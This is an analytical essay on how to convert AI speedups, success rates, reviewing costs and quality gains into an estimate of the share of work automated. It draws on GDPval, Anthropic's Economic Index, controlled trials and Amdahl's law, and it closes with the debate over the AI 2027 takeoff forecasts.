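| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x | 1.13x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x | 1.18x | 1.63x |

A cost figure of 1.18x means that the professional working alone costs 1.18 times as much.

Reviewing a model's output takes 27% of the time a professional would need to do the task unaided, so the model must succeed just over 27% of the time to break even. GPT-4o's success rate is well below that, and using it would slow a professional down. o4-mini's is barely above it. GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as a professional, but with one try it saves only 11% of the professional's time.

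The win rate is a strict standard, because a draft can be usable and still lose to an experienced professional's. When other experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If people redid only the drafts rated bad or catastrophic, at most 18% of GPT-5's work would need redoing, and the one-try speedup would be about 2.2. The calculation also leaves out the time companies spend reviewing human work. If they spent 109 minutes on that review too, GPT-5's one-try speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

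Other omissions favor the AI. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to write instructions. The tasks came with complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length. The calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of the failures.

Lijo lets the time to repair a failed draft range from zero to the time for a full redo, which puts GPT-5's one-try speedup between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure is the 404 minutes the work takes without AI divided by the time to generate and review one draft, so it would be the same if every draft were perfect. These are 2025 models, and a better one would come closer to that ceiling. But as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, no model can save more than 73% of the time.

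### Anthropic's success-rate adjustment

Anthropic (2026) made a simpler adjustment in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The company had previously estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. Critics objected that workers have to check the AI's output, so Anthropic multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on that task. The estimate fell to 1.2 points using data from the Claude.ai chatbot, and to 1.0 using data from the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. Average success rates were 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API.

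Multiplying the time saved by the success rate treats failed attempts as if they took no time. In the 60-minute example, AI saves 45 minutes when it succeeds, and 70% of that is 31.5 minutes. The true average saving is 27 minutes, because the person also spends 15 minutes instructing and reviewing on each of the 30% of attempts that fail. Multiplying by the success rate can't turn a saving into a loss, so it gives a saving of 3.5 minutes for the 20-minute task, which actually takes an average of one minute longer with AI.

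Anthropic's actual method gives an even higher estimate because it scales the logarithm of the speedup. A successful attempt makes the 60-minute task four times faster. Multiplying the logarithm of 4 by 0.7 reduces that speedup to 2.6, whereas the formula for expected human time gives 1.8.

The method is defensible if a task has several parts and people use AI only on the parts where it works, which is the case Anthropic describes. That may be roughly true of experienced users, but not of someone who has to read the AI's work to find out that it failed.

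The success rates are uncertain, since Claude judged its own success from the transcripts. Each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a later reply may have fixed what looks like a failure. On Claude.ai, the estimated time with AI already includes some time spent correcting mistakes, so multiplying by the success rate may subtract that time twice. Users also tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to handle.

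In the same data, the success rate on the API fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. If overheads stay at 15 minutes, AI saves 10% of the time on a half-hour task and 40% on a five-hour task. If reviewing instead takes 27% of the original time, as in GDPval, and instructing takes 5 minutes, AI saves about 16% on both. Whether AI saves a larger share of time on longer tasks therefore depends on how reviewing time grows with task length, which is rarely measured.

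### Chaining steps to save checks

A reviewer does not have to check every step of a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes it straight to the next AI step. A data scientist might have AI fetch data, analyze it and draft a report, and then check only the report. Fetching and analyzing the data are then automated steps, drafting the report is an augmented step, and the three form a chain.

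If AI does one step, the expected human time is the time for one round of prompting and checking divided by the probability of success, since the worker tries again until it works. For a chain, it is the time to prompt and check the last step divided by the product of all the success probabilities. Their example has three steps, with times that can be read as minutes:

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking | AI success rate |
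|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the job takes 25 + 6 + 4 ÷ 0.9, or 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The chain succeeds only about one time in four, but each attempt takes the worker just 4 minutes. AI does the second step even though a person is better at it, because stopping for a person would require another check.

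This makes the share automated harder to define. The chain saves 60% of the 39 minutes the whole job takes by hand. But the two steps that no longer involve a person used to take 31 of those minutes, so by the model's definition AI has automated 79% of the original hours.

The result depends on assuming that checking a chain's final output takes no longer than checking its last step alone. If that check took more than about 9 minutes instead of 4, this chain would be slower than treating the steps separately. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and argue that chains still save time if the additional checking takes less time than doing the added step on its own. They also assume that the final check finds every error, but an error made while fetching data may be hard to see in a finished report.

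The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps each take 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes to prompt AI and check its output, with a 70% success rate. Giving just one of them to AI isn't worthwhile, because repeating failed attempts raises the average time to 8.6 minutes (6 ÷ 0.7). If the steps are next to each other, AI can do both in a chain that is prompted and checked once, which takes an average of 12.2 minutes (6 ÷ 0.7²) instead of 16 by hand. If a step that AI does badly separates them, AI does neither. The chain becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 61% per step, while each step alone would need 75%. A small improvement in AI can therefore shift several steps to AI at once, which makes it risky to extrapolate the share of work automated from a smooth rise in completion rates.

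There is some evidence that people already use AI this way. Demirer and colleagues matched data on Claude usage to job tasks and found that the tasks AI performs tend to come one after another. When the tasks suited to AI are scattered through a job, people use AI for fewer of them. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model generate it, but they found similar patterns in business processes whose order of steps practitioners had documented.

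### Costs that shrink and costs that grow

Better models mostly reduce the time spent redoing work. In the 60-minute example, redoing takes 18 of the person's 33 minutes at a 70% success rate. At 95%, it takes 3 of 18 minutes, and reviewing takes the most time. At 100%, the person still spends 15 minutes per task, which limits the speedup to a factor of 4. Dropping the review would raise that limit to 12.

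Failure rates have fallen quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Engineers can also write shorter instructions, because they can now hand over a loosely specified problem without describing the method. AI can do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change to its code, and estimated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People or other safeguards would have had to catch the rest.

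Total reviewing time can grow even if each review stays the same length. Suppose an engineer submits two changes a day, and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each one. That is an hour of review a day. If the engineer starts submitting eight changes a day, review takes four hours. To keep the total at an hour, each review would have to take seven and a half minutes. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

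Measurements from other companies point in the same direction, but they are hard to convert. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, has data on 22,000 developers. Its *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that the median time a pull request spends in review is 441.5% higher with high AI adoption than with low adoption. This is elapsed time rather than time a person spends reading, and the pull request may spend most of it waiting. The data therefore don't justify multiplying the 10 minutes of review in the example by 5.4, which would turn the 45% saving into a 28% loss.

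Surveys come closer to measuring human effort. ITPro reports that in a survey by the software company Harness, 81% of respondents said they spent more time on code review than before they had AI tools, and 28% put the increase at 30%. If reviews in the 60-minute example took 30% longer, the saving would fall only from 45% to 40%. In a 2026 survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 38% said AI-written code takes more effort to review than their colleagues' code. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, finds that developers often put the time they save into prompting and checking.

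Some evidence suggests that the burden is not increasing everywhere. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the time needed to merge AI agents' pull requests stayed fairly constant over the life of a project. It suggests, as a possible explanation, that developers get faster at judging the agents' work.

Some companies avoid the bottleneck by reviewing less. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* found 31% more pull requests merged without review, along with 54% more bugs per developer. Only 48% of the developers in Sonar's survey always check AI-written code before committing it. Less review lowers the measured time per task, but missed errors may need fixing later. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers with AI release more software but work longer hours and fix problems after the code is live.

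### Whether approved work counts as automated

Suppose the AI never fails at the 60-minute task, but company policy requires a person to spend 5 minutes instructing it and 10 minutes reviewing its work. AI has then automated 75% of the task as measured by time saved, but none of it if automation means that nobody has to be involved.

One reason to count AI work as automated even when a person must approve it is that companies check human work too. When a law firm partner approves a junior lawyer's draft, the junior lawyer still wrote it. Another reason is that growth economists mainly need to know how many hours of labor AI frees up, and those hours are available for other work whether or not someone signs off on the result.

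The argument against counting work as automated when a person must still approve it is that the approver limits how much gets done. If approval takes 5% of the original time, a team can work at most 20 times as fast, however cheap and fast the AI becomes. That limit matters more than the hours freed when forecasting when AI research could run without people. Counting only work that needs no approval can also give a much lower figure. In Anthropic's 2025 staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude, though they used it in more than half.

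Some statistics use neither standard. Anthropic's Economic Index counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over the task with little back-and-forth or only gives feedback as needed, whether or not they check the result later. About three-quarters of API exchanges in November 2025 were automated by this definition, but Claude judged only 49% of API exchanges successful. A forecaster who took three-quarters as the share of work automated would greatly overstate it.

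A practical test is to ask what would happen if the approval stopped. If reviewers reject 30% of the work and redo it by hand, AI hasn't automated that 30%. If they almost never find anything wrong, the approval may be a formality, but showing this takes extensive checking. Lijo calculates that, with an acceptable error rate of 0.85%, a company would need 352 consecutive error-free drafts to be 95% confident that it could stop reviewing.

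## Counting quality gains alongside time saved

AI can make work better without making it faster. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on a report with or without AI, but the report written with AI is worth 50% more to the client. The speedup is 1, so the time-saved formula gives zero, even though the analyst now produces 50% more value per hour.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave professionals two writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT on the second. About a fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so ChatGPT couldn't save them any time. Their grades still rose by 0.33 standard deviations with ChatGPT, but the group was small enough that this could be chance.

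People who can choose may use AI to finish sooner or to produce better work, depending on what their employer rewards. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran their trial at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where a head of office told them that performance reviews ignore how long people spend on work they deliver on time. Consultants there therefore have little reason to finish early. A measure that counts only time saved could show a larger gain from the same tool for someone paid per report, who has a strong reason to work faster.

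### Ways to treat quality

The simplest approach is to count only the time saved. This avoids having to judge what better work is worth, and it gives a fraction of the original hours, which is what a share automated is supposed to be. But it understates uplift whenever people use AI to do better work.

Another approach is to put a price on quality:

uplift in value = speedup × (value per task with AI ÷ value per task without AI)

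If the analyst's report took 40 minutes instead of 60 and was worth 20% more, the uplift would be 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8. This calculation is sound if the dollar values are real and clients would pay as much for additional reports. But few employers know what a better memo is worth. METR asked workers what AI was worth to them, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, mainly because the value of better work goes to employers.

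Researchers can measure quality gains without pricing them by asking how long a person without AI would need to reach the same quality. The answer is in hours, which are easy to convert into a share of work automated. However, some people could never reach that quality without AI, and others could but wouldn't spend the time. Counting hours that nobody would have spent overstates the gain, as it does with Cadillac tasks.

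Serial labor acceleration is how much faster staff would have to work without AI to achieve as much as they do with it. It combines speed, quality and changes in the mix of work in a single measure, which is close to what a forecaster of AI research needs. But nobody has seen a company whose staff were sped up this way, so people asked to estimate it have to guess. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, would rather ask employees who understand the different kinds of uplift in detail than survey an unbiased sample.

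### A writing experiment with two possible answers

Noy and Zhang's 453 participants included marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. They wrote press releases, short reports and delicate emails, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Three experienced professionals graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the writer had used AI. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, cut the average time by 40% and raised grades by 18%.

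Counting only the time saved, the uplift is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. Multiplying by 1.18 to include the quality gain raises it to 1.97. The share automated, calculated as 1 − 1/uplift, is 40% for time alone and 49% with quality included.

The multiplication is doubtful because it assumes that a piece graded 6 is worth twice as much as a piece graded 3, and nothing in the grading scale supports that. Average grades were 3.80 without ChatGPT and 4.53 with it, but the percentage gain in value depends on which grade is treated as having zero value.

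| Assumed value of a piece | Gain in value | Uplift | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same whatever the grade | 0% | 1.67 | 40% |
| $5 plus $1 per grade point | 8% | 1.80 | 45% |
| Proportional to the grade | 18% | 1.97 | 49% |
| Proportional to points above 1 | 26% | 2.10 | 52% |
| Proportional to points above 3 | 91% | 3.18 | 69% |

The second row uses the pay many participants received, a base of $10 for two pieces plus $1 per grade point. The last row fits an employer who has no use for a piece graded 3 and would lose money on anything graded lower.

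The graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between two grades for the same piece. Averaging over hundreds of pieces removes much of this noise, but it doesn't show how much a grade point is worth. The tasks didn't demand precise facts, and Noy and Zhang decided exhaustive fact-checking would cost too much. They expect time savings in real jobs to be smaller because workers will need to check facts.

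The averages also combine writers who benefited differently. Those with low grades on the first task gained one or two points with ChatGPT and saved about ten minutes. Those with high grades saved about as much time and kept their grades, so time saved accounts for most of their gain.

### Consultants with GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial in 2023 with 758 BCG consultants. About half of them worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 reached the last task in 28% less time, a speedup of 1.38. Their work was also better, but the size of the improvement depended on who graded it.

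| Graders | Average score without AI | Gain in points | Gain in percent | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe design students, creativity of single ideas | 4.04 | 0.47 | 12% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 7.10 | 1.22 | 17% | 38% |
| Business students | 4.38 | 1.31 | 30% | 44% |
| Shoe design students, all 18 tasks | 4.50 | 1.61 | 36% | 47% |

All scores are out of 10. The gain in points was nearly the same whether GPT-4 or the business students did the grading. The percentage gain calculated from GPT-4's scores is much lower because GPT-4 gave higher scores to begin with, but the estimate of how much work AI has automated should not depend on how generous the grader is.

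The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, the same problem Lijo used to work out the cost of missed errors. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 30% less time than those without GPT-4, but 60% were right, compared with 84% of those without it. Consultants given GPT-4 but no overview took 18% less time, and 71% were right.

The implied share for the group with the overview is 30% when only time is counted. Measured by correct recommendations per hour, the uplift is only 1.02 and the implied share is 2%, even before counting the harm to a client who follows bad advice. Yet graders who did not know the right answer scored this group's arguments 25% higher for coherence and persuasiveness. Using that score as the measure of quality would raise the share to 44%. The AI groups' arguments also scored higher among consultants who reached the wrong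 answer.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results don't show how often current models would mislead a consultant. But the gap between 2% and 44% comes entirely from the choice of quality measure, and estimates for better models will still depend on that choice.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran an experiment that put a dollar value on quality. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions with one of 13 AI models or with none. They earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

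AI raised base pay per minute by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24, and the average grade by 18%, from 3.32 to 3.91. Total pay per minute rose by 146%, from $0.73 to $1.79. Merali attributes 53% of that increase to speed and 47% to quality. With the two pay increases written as multipliers of 1.81 and 2.46, the usual formula gives the share of work automated as 45% for speed alone and 59% with quality included.

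Quality adds so much here because of the bonus threshold. Increasing 1.81 by the 18% gain in grades would give only 2.14, or a share of 53%. But bonuses added very roughly 44% to the pay of people with AI and 6% to the pay of people without it, because many more people with AI earned them. With a different threshold or bonus, the same work would have produced a different uplift. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier experiment on translation, a high-quality translation earned about 2.2 times as much as a satisfactory one, rather than twice as much.

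The 81% speed figure is also a poor basis for a share of hours. Merali reports that tasks took about 26 minutes on average across all participants and about 25 minutes without AI, which is hard to reconcile with AI saving 45% of total time. One possible explanation is that averaging people's pay per minute gives a lot of weight to those who finish very quickly.

Merali also found that each year of model progress cut task times by 8%, but newer models did not raise the quality of people's work further, even though the models' own unassisted output improved. Merali concludes that people stop once their work meets a fixed standard. If so, a time-only measure misses the quality gain from having AI at all, but captures most of the difference between one model and the next.

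*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) held quality roughly constant instead of putting a value on it. The researchers work for Figma, a design software company, and tested its AI tool on 50 designers and 50 product managers. Participants edited a social media app until it matched a reference image, and moderators from an outside firm stopped the timer only after checking the match.

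AI cut the total time by 27%, or by 20% if each of the three tasks counts equally. Product managers saved 35% and designers saved 17%, but the designers' saving was barely statistically significant, and there was no clear saving for them in another version of the analysis.

These times cover only people who finished. On the hardest task, AI raised the completion rate among product managers by 38 percentage points, from roughly 37% to 75%. People who could finish only with AI have no completion time without it for comparison, so the time saved leaves out their gain.

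Results in law vary with the tool. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt-collection cases. It also describes an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which highlighting legal complaints with AI cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A 2025 trial described in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and the legal research tool Vincent AI each improved the quality of most of the legal work tested.

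*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reviews controlled writing trials and finds that AI reliably makes people faster but has mixed effects on quality. A forecaster therefore can't apply Noy and Zhang's 18% quality gain to other jobs.

### Whether better work counts as automated work

The main objection to including quality is that a quality gain shows augmentation and doesn't measure the share of work automated. For the analyst whose report is worth 50% more, the formula gives a share of 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, even though the analyst still spends the full hour on the report. If AI made the report ten times as valuable, the formula would give 90%, and the report would still take the full hour.

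The usual argument for counting quality gains is that models of growth and research need to account for value. An hour that produces 50% more value raises output as much as a 1.5x speedup would, and a company that gets better research ideas from the same staff makes faster progress even if they work the same hours.

This is a good reason to include quality in uplift, but it doesn't make the 33% a share of work automated. A model that takes productivity as an input can use the 1.5 directly. If the model accepts only a share of work automated, the 33% can represent the share of old work that AI would have to take over to raise output by the same amount. A forecaster who wants to know how close AI is to working without people should leave out the 33%.

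But the objection goes too far in treating a quality gain as evidence of augmentation. A third of Noy and Zhang's participants with ChatGPT said they had submitted its first output unedited. Those who edited worked for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and ChatGPT users' grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. The work improved largely because ChatGPT did most of the writing. AI's share of the drafting may therefore have been well above 40%, but measuring it requires looking at which parts of the work ChatGPT and the participants each did.

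Better work can also save someone else's time, and that counts toward time saved. Suppose the analyst still spends 60 minutes on each report, but the manager now spends 10 minutes correcting it instead of 30. Their combined time falls from 90 minutes to 70, a saving of 22%. Measuring this requires timing the manager too, but it doesn't require assigning a value to quality.

### Speed at the expense of quality

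The same accounting applies when AI makes work faster but worse. Stewart and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which programmers using Cursor's AI agent finished tasks faster at first. But the quality of their code fell, and the accumulated problems slowed later work.

Suppose a feature used to take 10 hours to build and 5 to maintain. With AI it takes 7 hours to build, but the code is worse and takes 8 to maintain. A trial that timed only the building would show a 30% saving, but the total is 15 hours either way.

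Work can also become longer without becoming better, as AI-written code often does. If AI saves the writer of a report 30 minutes but makes the report so much longer that ten readers each spend 4 extra minutes on it, the organization loses 10 minutes overall. A grader who reads one copy may not notice this loss.

Surveys that ask only about time can't detect such losses. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers estimated how much time AI saved them and how much their output volume had changed. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.008, and 36% of users said their output had fallen. This suggests that workers' reported time savings are a poor guide to what their employers gain, although output volume doesn't measure quality either.

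## Inverting Amdahl's law to get a share automated

Forecasters usually convert a speedup into a share automated by inverting Amdahl's law. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run on several processors at once. The rest takes as long as before and soon makes up most of the running time. The same arithmetic applies when AI speeds up only part of a working day.

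### From a split day to a formula

Suppose someone works eight hours a day, and AI makes them five times as fast at work that used to fill six of those hours. That work now takes 1.2 hours. The other two hours don't change, so the whole day's work takes 3.2 hours, a speedup of 2.5.

To write this generally, let f be the fraction of the original time that went to the improved part, k the speedup on that part, and S the overall speedup. If the original day counts as 1, the unchanged part takes 1 − f and the improved part takes f/k, which gives Amdahl's law:

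S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

The two unchanged hours remain however large k gets, so this person can never work more than four times as fast. In general, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

A forecaster has S and wants f. The time the work takes with AI, as a fraction of the original, is 1/S. By the formula it is also 1 − f(1 − 1/k). Setting these equal and solving for f gives

f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/k)

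This fraction divides the share of time saved overall by the share saved on the improved part. In the example, AI saves 60% of the day and 80% of the time on the improved part, so that part made up 60/80 = 75% of the day, or six hours out of eight. If the improved part needs no human time with AI, k is infinite, the denominator is 1, and f equals the share of time saved overall.

| Overall speedup S | f if k is infinite | f if k = 5 | f if k = 2 |
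|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 21% | 33% |
| 1.33 | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | |
| 20 | 95% | | |

The blank cells are combinations that cannot occur. The overall speedup is a kind of average of the speedups on different parts of the work, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For example, S = 20 and k = 5 give a share of 119%. A share above 100% means the forecaster has set k too low or used an S that doesn't measure time on the old tasks.

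A k of 5 is close to Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for the Claude chatbot, which METR describes as an 80% cut in the time for a task. Many forecasters avoid estimating k by treating it as infinite. Kwa does this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where an f of 0.25 to 0.5 corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

The value of f is the share of work automated, meaning work that takes little or no human time, only in the column for infinite k. In the other columns, f is the share of work that AI speeds up, and people still spend a fifth or half as long on that work as before.

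### Two unknowns and one measurement

Most trials report S but not k. A speedup of 2 could mean that AI does half the work alone, that it makes 62.5% of the work five times faster, or that it makes everything twice as fast. More generally, the share of work that AI speeds up could be anything from 1 − 1/S to 100%.

The same number, 1 − 1/S, is the largest share of the original hours that AI can have fully automated, as long as it didn't slow down the rest of the work. At a speedup of 2, that share is at most half, because automating more would have saved more than half of the time. AI can slow down the rest of the work when tasks are chained. In Demirer and colleagues' three-step example, AI saved 60% of the time but automated 79% of the original hours, because the step that still involved a person took almost twice as long as before.

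To narrow the range, a researcher has to measure k or f separately. Timing people only on tasks where they use AI usually overestimates k, because people choose tasks that AI is good at. METR objects to the 80% figure for this reason. If S = 1.2, assuming k = 5 gives a share of 21%, but if k is actually 2, the share is 33%. Overestimating k therefore lowers the estimated share, which is easy to miss because overestimating S raises it.

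Computer scientists have an easier version of this problem, since they know how many processors they used. Karp and Flatt (1990), in *Measuring parallel processor performance*, proposed a metric for the part of a program that extra processors don't help. Lecture slides from HPI, a German computer science institute, write it as

e = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Here N is the number of processors, and e is 1 − f with N in place of k. The slides also give a check that needs several measurements. If e grows with N, the program has an overhead problem.

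The same check could work for AI. Suppose a team gets an overall speedup of 1.43 from a model that doubles its coding speed, and 1.75 from a later model that makes coding ten times faster. The formula gives an unimproved share of 40% with the first model and 52% with the second. If AI is helping with the same tasks, that share should not have grown, so something else is taking time, perhaps reviewing the extra code. The check can miss this overhead if the later model also helps with new tasks, because new tasks lower the unimproved share while overhead raises it.

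### Slowdowns and negative shares

In Becker and colleagues' trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The formula then gives an automated share of −19% with k infinite and −24% with k = 5, which is impossible because a share of work can't be negative.

The formula fails here because the forecaster has assumed that k is above 1. Developers used AI on about 84% of the issues where the researchers allowed it. If those issues would have taken 84% of the total work time without AI, and the whole slowdown came from them, then AI made them take about 23% longer, which is a k of 0.82. With that k, the formula correctly gives f = 84%, but this is only the share of work on which developers used AI.

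A slowdown also doesn't prove that AI automated nothing. AI might have written whole functions for developers, who then lost more time prompting it and checking the results than they saved. S measures only the net effect, so a forecaster who wants to know how much of the code AI wrote has to look at who wrote what.

Replacing negative shares with zero biases any average upward. If AI saves no time and two small trials find savings of 10% and −10% by chance, the average is correctly zero. Replacing the −10% with zero raises the average to 5%.

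### Changing tasks and parallel agents

Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same work, but people change what they work on when they have AI. In METR's more extreme example, an engineer spent half of an eight-hour day on pull requests before AI. AI made those five times faster, so the inversion should give f = 50% with k = 5.

| Uplift used for S | S | f from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | 1.67 | 50% |
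| In value | 2.24 | 69% |
| On new tasks | 3 | 83% |

Only the uplift on old tasks gives the right share. The 83% is also a real quantity, since pull requests would take 20 of the 24 hours needed to do the engineer's new tasks by hand, but nobody worked such a day before AI. The 69% isn't a share of anyone's hours. Amdahl's law can't handle uplift in value, but it can be handled by formulas such as CES production functions, which let more of one kind of output partly make up for less of another.

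The law also adds up the times for the two parts, which is correct only if they happen one after the other. An AI agent can work while the person does something else. Suppose someone has four hours of coding and four hours of other work, and an agent takes over the coding but needs the same four hours for it. The person does the other work in the meantime, so everything is finished in four hours instead of eight. A forecaster who compares the agent's time with the person's would set k to 1, and the formula would divide by zero.

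The calculation works if both S and k count only the person's time. The person now spends no time on coding, so k is infinite, S is 2 and f is 50%. If they spend an hour instructing the agent and checking its code, S falls to 1.6 and k to 4, and f is still 50%. But METR's experiment showed that people who run agents in the background find it hard to record their own time.

### Many small speedups or a few complete ones

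Different uses of AI can produce the same speedup. Suppose two jobs each consist of ten one-hour tasks. AI takes 12 minutes off every task in one job and takes over two tasks entirely in the other. Both jobs now take eight hours, a speedup of 1.25, so the formula with infinite k gives a share automated of 20% for both.

With any mix of speedups, 1 − 1/S equals the sum of each task's share of the original time multiplied by the fraction of that time saved. It therefore always gives the share of hours that AI has freed, which is needed to estimate how much labor becomes available for other work.

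The 20% is a poor basis for extrapolation, though, because the speedup can grow differently in the two jobs. In the job where AI helps a little with everything, better help with the same tasks could raise the speedup to 5 or 10. In the job where AI already does two tasks alone, the speedup stays at 1.25 until AI can help with a third. A forecaster who sees only the 20% can't tell which job it came from. A list of tasks with the speedup on each would distinguish the two jobs and show how much of the work AI doesn't yet help with.

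### How measurement error carries over

An error of a given size in the measured speedup changes the estimated share most when the speedup is small. If automated tasks take no time (k is infinite), a small error in the overall speedup S changes the estimated share f by about that error divided by S². Reporting a speedup of 1.2 when the true value is 1.1 raises the estimated share from 9% to 17%, while reporting 20 when the true value is 10 raises it only from 90% to 95%.

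METR's estimates from late 2025 are in the sensitive range. For the returning developers, the estimated share is 18% if k is infinite, with a confidence interval from −9% to 38%. If k is 2, the estimate doubles to 36%, with an interval from −18% to 76%. Neither interval accounts for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

An error that affects every measurement in a series can also change the shape of a trend. With infinite k, the value multipliers from METR's survey (1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027) convert to automated shares of 23%, 50% and 60%, which are at best upper limits. If respondents reported twice their true gains, the true multipliers would be 1.15, 1.5 and 1.75, and the shares would be 13%, 33% and 43%. The share would then rise by 20 percentage points between 2025 and 2026 instead of 27, while the rise between 2026 and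 2027 would barely change.

At high speedups, a factor-of-two error in S changes the estimated share automated only slightly, but it causes a factor-of-two error in the work left for people. Going from 90% to 95% automated, for example, halves the remaining work. The stability of the share is therefore less reassuring for judging how close AI is to working without people, which depends on the work left.

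The same problem affects predictions of a speedup from an automated share. Automating 95% of the work allows a speedup of at most 20, and automating 97.5% allows at most 40. Nobody can currently measure a share of work to within 2.5 percentage points, so a predicted speedup of 20 or more depends on differences in the share that are too small to measure.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

Forecasters have argued about this last few percent over AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how many times faster AI software would improve at each of the scenario's milestones than with human researchers alone. Amdahl's law puts a limit on how much of the original work could stay at its old speed:

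| Milestone | Estimated speedup | Most work that could stay at its old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | 0.05% |

The last figure is one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. Newman (2025) argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speedups this large require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of AI research. That research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, some of which will be harder to automate than others. An example in the discussion under the post has 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is vastly better than people at most of them but no help with ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

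Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection, and argued that the time people now spend on an activity doesn't limit the pace of progress, because AI can make that time more productive. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI helps only with choosing. By Amdahl's law, the pace of progress can at most double. But if the AI also chooses so well that researchers learn three times as much from each experiment, progress is six times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that AI could become far better than people at choosing experiments, and that AI-generated data will ease the shortage of human data.

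This is a sound objection to applying Amdahl's law to research progress, and also a reason not to invert a speedup in that progress. The formula would turn the factor of 6 into a share of 83%, although AI took over only half of the original hours. Newman replies that research isn't simply the product of two factors, so better choices can't make up for every slow activity. He also expects AI to become good at carrying out experiments before it becomes good at choosing them, in which case the benefit of better choices would arrive late.

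Greenblatt instead replied in the discussion that the milestones already require AI to do the bottleneck work, since a "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition at least as good as the best human researchers at the whole job, and 30 times faster. In the example with 200 activities, the ten hardest would then also go 30 times faster, and the cap would rise from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt thought that an argument against such speedups would have to be based on a shortage of computing power for experiments. He still found the scenario's multipliers too high.

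Newman accepted that he had applied Amdahl's law largely because he misunderstood the milestones. But defining a milestone so that no bottleneck remains doesn't show that AI will reach it soon. If a few activities are very hard to automate, they will delay the milestone instead of limiting the speedup after it. The disagreement is then about when AI will reach the milestone, which Amdahl's law doesn't predict.

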